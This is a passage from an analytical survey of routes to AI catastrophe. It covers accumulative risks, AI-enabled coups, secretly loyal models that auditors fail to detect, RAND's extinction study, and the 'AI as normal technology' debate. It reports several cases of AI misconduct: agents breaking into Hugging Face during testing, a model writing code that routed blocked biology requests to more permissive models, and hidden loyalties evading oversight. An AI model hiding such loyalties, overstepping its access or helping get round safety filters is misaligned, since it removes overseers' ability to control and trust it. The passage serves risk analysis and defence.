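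Existing evidence mostly covers one harm at a time. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the 24 risks separately, although some of the risks overlap or affect each other. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If a single cause would produce all 18 catastrophes or none, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this combined chance, and they think the catastrophes are probably linked.

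*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) simulates 500,000 runs by a company's AI agents, each with 12 important steps. On average, something triggers dangerous behaviour in 3% of runs, but a shared factor makes the triggers tend to occur together. With the study's settings, the rate is about 0.25% when that factor is at its average level and about 28% when it is two standard deviations worse. A company that tested its agents only in ordinary conditions could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

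But the study's numbers are illustrative, and it simulates one company's agents, not a society. Simulating Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would also require estimates of how much unemployment weakens a government, or how much distrust slows the repair of a power grid. Researchers could start by checking whether places with less trust or more unemployment took longer to recover from similar storms. If those places recovered just as fast, INTERACTION would look much weaker.

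Slow harms are also hard to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rules, but over many conversations the assistant could make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. A safety test that checked one answer at a time would find nothing wrong. Even if the user became isolated, researchers would have to work out whether the assistant had caused it or the user had turned to the assistant because they were already lonely.

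Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" for everyday harms like this, but they don't claim that these harms threaten civilisation. They also point out that repeated use of AI can do people good. Their argument supports studying users over months or years, but it isn't evidence that the harms will lead to collapse.

### Local monitoring and central oversight

Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of existential risk need different safeguards. For decisive risks, she proposes international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules and a coordinated emergency response, similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector, such as finance or health, and share what they find. She would combine both approaches in a tiered system.

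Sharing reports matters because a common fault can look minor to each regulator. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns that critical infrastructure could fail if much of it relies on a single AI model. If hospitals, banks and electricity companies all used the same faulty model, each regulator might see a few unexplained errors, and only someone who compared their reports would see the pattern. Testing each system separately wouldn't be enough either, since *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that individually safe agents can behave unsafely as a group.

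Some methods for assessing these risks already exist. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies an established engineering approach and includes a check for minor risks that combine and amplify each other. Deciding when to act is harder. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of danger thresholds to later work. She models this kind of monitoring on the work of financial regulators, who largely missed the build-up to the 2008 crisis. Strong central oversight could also concentrate power, an outcome Bales considers especially important to prevent.

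### Present harms and existential risk

Many people treat AI's present harms and its existential risks as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this separation is a mistake, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses can be early stages of an existential catastrophe. People who work on these harms would then be reducing existential risk too, whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

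The two groups can also share methods. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers first tried to make AI models easier to interpret in order to deal with social harms such as unfair decisions, and that similar work now helps those who worry about existential risk.

But Kasirzadeh accepts that a link between the two subjects doesn't make every social harm an existential one. An unfair hiring algorithm can ruin someone's career without making society any less able to survive a blackout. The accumulative hypothesis gives most reason to work on harms that weaken society's ability to recover, such as distrust of emergency warnings or the loss of people who can run essential services by hand. A hospital that can operate for a week without its computers would be safer from a cyberattack, an accident or a storm, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

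## People who use AI to seize power or kill on a large scale

AI can also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants, if the user wants to rule everyone else or kill them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* calls such dangers misuse risks. Making AI more obedient doesn't reduce these risks and could increase them. An AI that always obeys its owner is less likely to take over, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to be a dictator.

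### How a few people could seize power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could stop such refusals from being an obstacle. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, came to the subject from studying takeoff speeds, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The subjects are closely related because a coup would be much easier for a project whose AI had suddenly become far more capable than everyone else's.

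In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize power illegitimately. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

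Advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup, since armed robots could take all their orders from one person. After the coup, the new ruler could even replace the people who had supported it.

AI could also be secretly loyal to one person, such as the head of the company that built it, while appearing to serve the law and the public. If AI does the company's research, the head could order it to make the next generation of AI loyal in the same way. Each generation could then do the same to the next, until the army buys systems that secretly serve the head of the company.

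A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. An AI company's leaders might do this in the name of security. They could then use it to develop weapons without involving engineers who might alert the public, or to hack the army's existing robots. They might not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

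Davidson and colleagues tell a story that combines all three. In 2030, the American government puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of a project to build superintelligence. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The military tests the systems, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

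At first, Reeves wants to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, not to rule the country. Many careful people in his position might share that motive.

### Would anyone let it happen?

Governments and generals have good reasons to prevent coups. They could buy AI from several suppliers, keep human soldiers in important units and make sure no one person can command every robot. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious, but think competition between countries could push them to adopt robots before the safeguards are ready. They consider the danger greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors or if the military relies on fully autonomous systems. Neither condition is certain, and without them a plotter would face much the same resistance as in the past.

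Some people think a coup might be the lesser evil. Suppose that a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. The expected loss without a coup is then 20%. A coup that ended the race between AI developers, and with it the danger of an AI takeover, would reduce the loss to 10%. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* concluded from this that the case for preventing coups is particularly weak. Davidson, however, has argued that rule by one person could be even worse than rule by AI.

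The reply is that a coup would rarely prevent an AI takeover. A plotter has to trust AI with enormous power and can't ask many people to watch over it, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI is misaligned, it can keep the power for itself. A human coup therefore succeeds mainly when the AI is obedient, and an obedient AI was already unlikely to take over. The coup still causes a 10% loss, and the small reduction in the risk of AI takeover offsets very little of it.

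This reply seems right about the plotter's own AI. But it works less well if other countries are also racing to build superintelligence, since one of their systems might be misaligned even if the plotter's isn't.

### Making a coup harder

Many safeguards would help against both coups by people using AI and takeovers by AI itself. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to check AI for secret loyalties. They also want developers to be open about what their systems can do, monitor them for suspicious activity, and improve security against insiders who might tamper with training.

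A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But a leader can't remove all of them alone, particularly government oversight and terms of service built into the technology. A leader might also never consider a coup without a clear opportunity.

Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Some participants in the discussion wanted companies never to build a version without such refusals, even for internal use. Others worried that an AI with firm values of its own would be impossible to correct if those values turned out to be bad. An AI that refused to help but still let people switch it off or retrain it would avoid much of this problem, though a plotter who controlled its training could then remove the refusal.

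Oversight can also become part of the struggle for power. Another participant imagined leaders who respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would at least be by their side. This is a good reason to divide oversight among people who don't trust each other.

### When a coup looks like an AI takeover

A coup by someone whose AI is secretly loyal to them is hard to tell from a takeover by the AI itself. In the story about Reeves, the AI hides its aims from everyone who tests it, spreads through the armed forces and then turns on the government. Witnesses would probably think that AI had taken over until Reeves appeared.

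*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes secret loyalties from the hidden goals that AI researchers have worried about for a decade, in response to the objection that secret loyalties may be nothing new. One difference is that a person chose the AI's goal. Another is that the AI is supposed to hand over the power after seizing it.

A leader who uses AI to seize power might not end up in control. *AI-enabled coups* considers a leader who believes they are in charge after a coup, while the AI is almost certain to end up in control and keeps the leader only because it is convenient for dealing with other countries. As with Critch's automated companies, the test is whether the AI resists. If Reeves ordered the robots back to their bases and they went, he would be in control. If they stayed, it would be an AI takeover with a human spokesman. But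 Reeves might never give such an order, especially if his AI adviser influenced what he wanted.

#### How realistic is secret loyalty?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into freely downloadable models, and that tests of a model's behaviour alone can miss these loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) describes one experiment in which auditors questioned such models directly and never got them to reveal the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for.

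The models showed these loyalties only under particular conditions. A coup like the one in the story would probably require a model to judge for itself when and how to help the person it secretly serves, and nobody has shown that a model can do this. The experiments are better evidence that a secret loyalty can be hard to find than that anyone could use one to take over a country.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. If so, an AI can come to favour a powerful person without anyone planning it, which doesn't fit neatly into the usual distinction between misuse and misalignment. Such favouritism is also becoming more dangerous as militaries adopt AI. *A research agenda for secret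 loyalties* notes that AI already serves millions of military personnel and helps choose targets.

#### Is it easier to catch than misalignment?

Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that an AI's secret loyalty to a person is easier to detect than misalignment, because auditors can list the likely culprits and check whether a model favours each of them. The list might include about 25 especially worrying people, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more with access to the training of leading models. Nobody could make a similar list of all the strange goals a misaligned AI might have.

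A culprit probably also has to instruct an AI that does research in ordinary language, so companies could monitor what their staff ask AI to do. Defenders might learn to recognise a planted loyalty by studying models they have tampered with themselves, though Banerjee doesn't claim this is likely to work. If they trace a loyalty to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model. Fixing a misaligned model gives less reassurance, because the next one may go wrong for the same reason.

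Models from different companies could also check each other's work. This should work better against secret loyalty than against misalignment, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all.

These reasons for optimism are good when the culprit is a junior employee with a grudge but much weaker when the culprit runs the company. Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and states, so the most dangerous secret loyalties could be the hardest to catch. A chief executive may be able to get around the monitoring and is hard to dismiss. Checks between companies also fail if one company's AI is far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

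*A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes safeguards against part of this problem. AI companies would restrict access to the training process for everyone, including executives. Governments would buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from someone other than the company they are testing.

### Could anyone kill everybody?

Some people might want to kill rather than rule. The best-known study of whether AI could help kill everyone comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

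They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to continue the species.

Nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if AI launched all of them at the places that would burn most, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The results would be horrific, but some people would survive and might be able to rebuild.

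Vermeer's team considered engineered diseases a plausible threat and concluded that a combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, as many would once they understood the danger.

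*Geoengineering*, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, was another plausible threat. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't do that, because people could move, even to the poles. Whoever made the gases would have to evade international monitoring while producing them on that scale.

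#### What an AI would need

According to Vermeer's account, an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on after the people who supported it were gone

Vermeer thinks that somebody could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to, but that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. He doesn't want to halt AI development, because people would lose too many of its benefits.

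The list is also useful for thinking about human killers. A group that wanted everyone dead could give the AI that aim and make the early steps easier by helping it get into factories or laboratories. But the group's members would die too, perhaps before the last isolated communities did, so the AI would still have to finish the killing without them, which would be about as hard as if no one had helped.

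Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that extinction would be much easier once AI had taken control. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a few people build weapons for a made-up reason. It might also have billions of years to find the survivors.

This criticism is fair if someone uses the study to dismiss a takeover. The obstacles RAND identified matter most while people can still resist, and a small community on a remote island couldn't hide forever from an AI that runs the world. But the criticism assumes that AI has already taken over, which is the most disputed part of the argument for a takeover. RAND's findings are better evidence about attacks by a terrorist group or hostile state, which would have to succeed while everyone else fought back.

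The study also covered only three kinds of threat. A much more intelligent AI might invent a method that the three researchers hadn't thought of, though it might also invent new defences if it worked for people trying to protect themselves.

### Biological weapons and the misuse companies have found

AI could make it easier to carry out an attack that is catastrophic but doesn't cause extinction. ABC News reports that even in RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people rather than AI would oversee it and carry it out. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also from RAND, argues that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. This doesn't contradict Vermeer, since such a weapon could kill millions and still leave almost everyone alive.

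It does fit poorly with Anthropic's view of its own models at the time. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can't give the same assurance about its current models, so it has restricted what they will do in biology. Anthropic and the RAND researchers may still disagree about 2025, but they now agree that the risk deserves precautions.

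The report describes misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. In one case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have made a virus more harmful, though similar work can also lead to vaccines. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it.

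Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told it was a fix for excessive refusals.

The five cases are good evidence that blocking requests at one company achieves much less if a user can take them to another. They aren't evidence that someone tried to build a weapon, because the company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

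Other cases involved governments. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security programs detected it. People mostly chose the targets and adjusted the instructions. Other users built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Such surveillance would help a ruler stay in power after a coup, but existing governments can use it too.

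A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find ways around European trade controls. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, looked ordinary. A coup plotter could similarly split a plan into ordinary-looking requests, and an AI that refused to help with coups might help with one without recognising it.

These cases can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and nobody can count the misuse it failed to notice. Almost none of them involved its most capable models. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, that people who misuse AI have found other tools, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

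### War from fear of falling behind

States could also use AI to fight each other. ABC News reports that many researchers worry less about AI deciding to end humanity than about people or nations using it to wipe out their adversaries. In its report, RAND concluded that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing anyone to use nuclear weapons, but warned that this could change if countries brought AI into the nuclear "decision chain".

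AI could make war more likely even if people kept every weapon under their own control. Suppose one country expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI in two years. It thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a war now and almost none later. The rival promises not to abuse its advantage, but nothing could force it to keep that promise once it had the advantage. The first country might attack even though both would prefer peace.

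Fear of a coup could add to the danger. A leader who had just used AI to seize one country might well be willing to use it against others, so neighbours would have a reason to act before the new regime grew stronger.

The main counterargument is that attacking a nuclear power is an extremely bad gamble. Retaliation would almost certainly cause damage, while the rival's future advantage is only a forecast, and AI forecasts change every few months. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't start a war to stop the Soviet Union from getting them, even though it expected that to happen.

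That history is encouraging, but the Americans faced the loss of a lead, not permanent domination. A country that expected to lose its independence forever might take greater risks. Nuclear deterrence also does less to prevent smaller attacks, such as sabotage of a rival's data centres. These seem more likely than a sudden all-out war, and one of them could start a conflict that neither side had planned.

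### Which of these outcomes would last?

Extinction is permanent, but most wars and pandemics would leave survivors who might rebuild. It is harder to judge whether a dictatorship would be permanent. Most past dictatorships eventually ended, but AI could block some of the ways they did.

| What can end a dictatorship | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| The ruler's guards or generals turn on them | Loyal robots might never do so |
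| The people revolt | Surveillance could find the organisers early, and the ruler would not need the strikers' work |
| The ruler dies | AI could keep obeying a chosen heir, or the ruler's old instructions |
| Another country defeats the regime | Little, unless the regime has much stronger AI than everyone else |

A coup in one country wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe as long as other countries had comparable AI. Robots and surveillance could make the new regime very stable at home, but other countries could still defeat it, outcompete it or shelter its opponents.

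Davidson and colleagues suggest, however, that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI, probably the United States. If that country's lead was large enough, the new ruler could defeat other countries before they caught up, leaving no outside power to end the regime. A war could have the same result without a coup if the winner ended up with AI that nobody else could resist. Such a war might do more lasting harm than a pandemic even if it killed far fewer people.

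## The view that AI's harms will be of familiar kinds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will cause serious harm, but mostly of kinds that earlier technologies have caused. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect accidents, misuse, lost jobs, inequality and weaker institutions. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

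"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to cover technologies as important as electricity. It argues that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions use it, and that this use will change over decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The paper leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't address a coup by robot soldiers.

Among other critics, Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone can test the case for a takeover, and Newport doubts that anyone knows how to build superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that people would therefore lose control.

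### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI.

In chess, a computer calculates so fast that a human partner can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this. For example, they predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than a trained team with simple software, because much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance.

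Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a very capable AI can't cause a catastrophe unless it gets power. People who fear a takeover mostly try to give AI good aims, so that it would be safe even if it became powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming powerful.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that there is no reason for the limits of ability to lie near the level of today's best humans. In its example, professional pundits in 1980 might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but researchers later found people who did better, and then better ways to combine their forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never proposed a fixed limit, and that better data and tools, including AI, improve human teams too.

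That answer works only while the people in the team improve its decisions. If military strategy or running a company became like chess, where people now add nothing to the AI's play, the people using AI would be following its advice.

Still, the distinction is useful because anyone who predicts a takeover then has to explain how AI would get power. People might hand power over, as in gradual disempowerment. AI might also take some for itself, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face.

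### How fast people adopt AI

For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet spotted the infection.

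The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, rather than the most careful hospitals, determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can open ChatGPT without waiting for their hospital to buy anything, and in one study 76% had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a different survey, in which most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

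By September 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI. AI has reached people quickly, but the number of users doesn't measure how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel still thinks people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

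Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good case that most of the economy will change slowly at first. But *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on to resemble earlier technologies.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against some dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. AI that escapes during testing can also do harm before any organisation adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but OpenAI was only testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

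### When AI does AI research

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption inside AI companies, which face few regulations and know how to use their own products. If AI makes these companies' research much faster, they might soon have systems that can overcome the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty.

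In a 2026 online note, Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. People had expected this to greatly increase output and make engineers obsolete, but the teams release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people to do the hard-to-define work between tasks.

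That remaining work limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go five times as fast. At 95%, it would go twenty times as fast. If AI did everything, people's speed would no longer limit it.

Recent tests suggest that AI still needs people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading agents wrote when they tried open-ended AI research.

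Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks where success is easy to check. AI has progressed rapidly on these tasks, but the researchers see a widening gap between them and open-ended work. This fits the 2025 essay's warning that benchmarks favour work that is easy to score.

The agents' weaknesses included creativity and judgment, but Narayanan accepts that AI might overcome these soon. The rejected papers are consistent with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research a lot before it can replace researchers.

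Narayanan and Kapoor now take *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, more seriously. In September 2025, they thought AI companies were nowhere close to it. They thought it wouldn't remove obstacles in the outside world, but admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended their framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks with the past. In his later note, he says that fully automatic self-improvement could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He thinks governments may do better to regulate that process than to limit computing power.

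The two camps had already found a good deal of common ground. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* authors. In it, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, that the world would not be normal if people developed and deployed such AI within a decade, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about whether a company could build such AI in a lab or would need a long period of trial and error in the real world.

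### Keeping control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use methods that engineers already use for other dangerous or complicated systems than rely on AI having good aims or on a person approving everything it does. They expect that the person would come to approve things without checking them, or that a company that required this approval would lose to a less careful rival.

Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers. It could give the AI access only to the accounts it needs, make payments reversible for a day, and have the system shut down if it sends more than £1 million in an hour. Staff could also audit it regularly and monitor it for unusual behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of work to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

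Narayanan and Kapoor think such checks would stop the paperclip maker early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This is a good answer to the worry about an AI that takes its orders too literally, but a weaker one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the AI understands what its owners want and behaves well until it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it.

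The AI Futures Project supports such controls for AI near human level but expects them to fail against AI far above that level, just as a strong password may keep out ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, still need to know whether their employees are loyal.

The spy comparison assumes that the AI is far more capable than its guards, which is part of what the two sides dispute. But ordinary controls can also fail because companies don't use them. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so their optimism depends on companies being more careful than OpenAI was.

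The joint statement is more cautious than the 2025 essay may sound. Both camps consider alignment unsolved and expect tests to miss some misaligned AI. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and think current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own.

#### Is a speculative risk a small one?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero, and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. By contrast, they think more observation is unlikely to settle much about the risk of nuclear war.

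The AI Futures Project doubts the contrast between AI and nuclear war, since forecasters disagree widely about both. It also compares AI to Covid in early March 2020, when predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions but people had good reason to prepare.

Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 even though its true risk could turn out to be zero, so the example doesn't make the risk from AI look smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI's risks. They object mainly to drastic restrictions based on probabilities that nobody can ground in past cases or a precise model.

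### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than restrictions. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a terrorist whether or not AI helped with the plan, and fixing security flaws in a hospital's software protects it from both human and AI hackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against *nonproliferation*, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning freely downloadable models. One leak could defeat it. It would also leave more businesses dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that governments can restrict nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, but that AI has no such bottleneck. They say downloadable models are only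 months behind the best ones.

But a few months could be enough to repair the software that a new model can break into. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, so modest restrictions and resilience can work together. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires many agencies, legislators and businesses to cooperate, while giving an order to a few AI companies is much simpler.

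Some resilience measures could make a takeover more likely. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would give defenders better tools and spread power more widely, but could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Other measures, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and research on risks, should help whatever AI turns out to be.

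Their claim that resilience offers protection in more possible futures than restriction does is therefore convincing for most of their proposals, but not for open release. Resilience also helps only if some people survive to recover, so it can't replace preventing extinction.

### Do AI companies gain from frightening people?

Some critics think AI companies promote dramatic scenarios because doing so benefits the companies. Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that such scenarios help the leading companies "recruit certain types of folks" (carried by ABC News). In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails policy.

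Money could also be a motive. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, and that the report came out shortly before the company planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, so regulators demand trials, but some of the drugs do work. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) warns readers that Anthropic has an interest in appearing to accelerate, then argues from other evidence that a crude form of self-improvement has already begun.

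Motives don't show who is right. They matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, as with the redacted evidence, and much less for Carlsmith's premises or the record of the Hugging Face attack, which anyone can examine. The other side also has interests, since AI companies want customers and regulators to believe their products are safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book based on their framework.

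### Common ground with those who fear slow harm

Narayanan and Kapoor say they focus on roughly what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. Like her, and like Bales in the polycrisis model, they worry about surveillance, inequality, distrust and concentrated power. But they think her account relies too much on attackers. Their own concern is what companies and governments will do in the ordinary pursuit of their interests. They also doubt that these harms would be existential.

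They disagree more sharply with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the economy will keep needing people. They expect that when AI automates a task, the task will become cheap and people will move to other work, including controlling AI. They call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect companies to resist because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. If AI became reliable, companies would lose that reason to keep people involved.

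The examples in "AI as Normal Technology" suggest that slow harms could be hard to correct. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was careful and succeeded, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit. Social media companies faced much less pressure to change, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm damaged someone's life or a country's politics. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media, since there would be no crash to investigate. Even if AI turns out to be a normal technology, people could take decades to agree that they were losing influence.

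## What would make one route likelier than another

The speed of AI progress is the clearest factor in which route is likelier, because the slow routes need time. People can't lose influence over several decades if AI becomes able to overpower them within two years. The likelier route also depends on whether one developer gets far ahead, whether alignment works, and how much authority people hand over before they know whether it works.

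### How fast AI improves

In a fast takeoff, one system could go far beyond human ability before its rivals catch up, as Bostrom's argument requires. Anyone who controlled that system would have an unusually good chance to seize power, so a fast takeoff makes a coup more likely, as well as the traditional takeover. In a slow takeoff, AI spreads through companies and armies first. People have more time to notice and fix problems, but there is also more time for competition to push them out of their jobs and for smaller harms to build up. Christiano's version of a takeover by many systems also fits a slow takeoff best, because it requires AI to be almost everywhere.

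#### Evidence from inside the AI companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's central estimate was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

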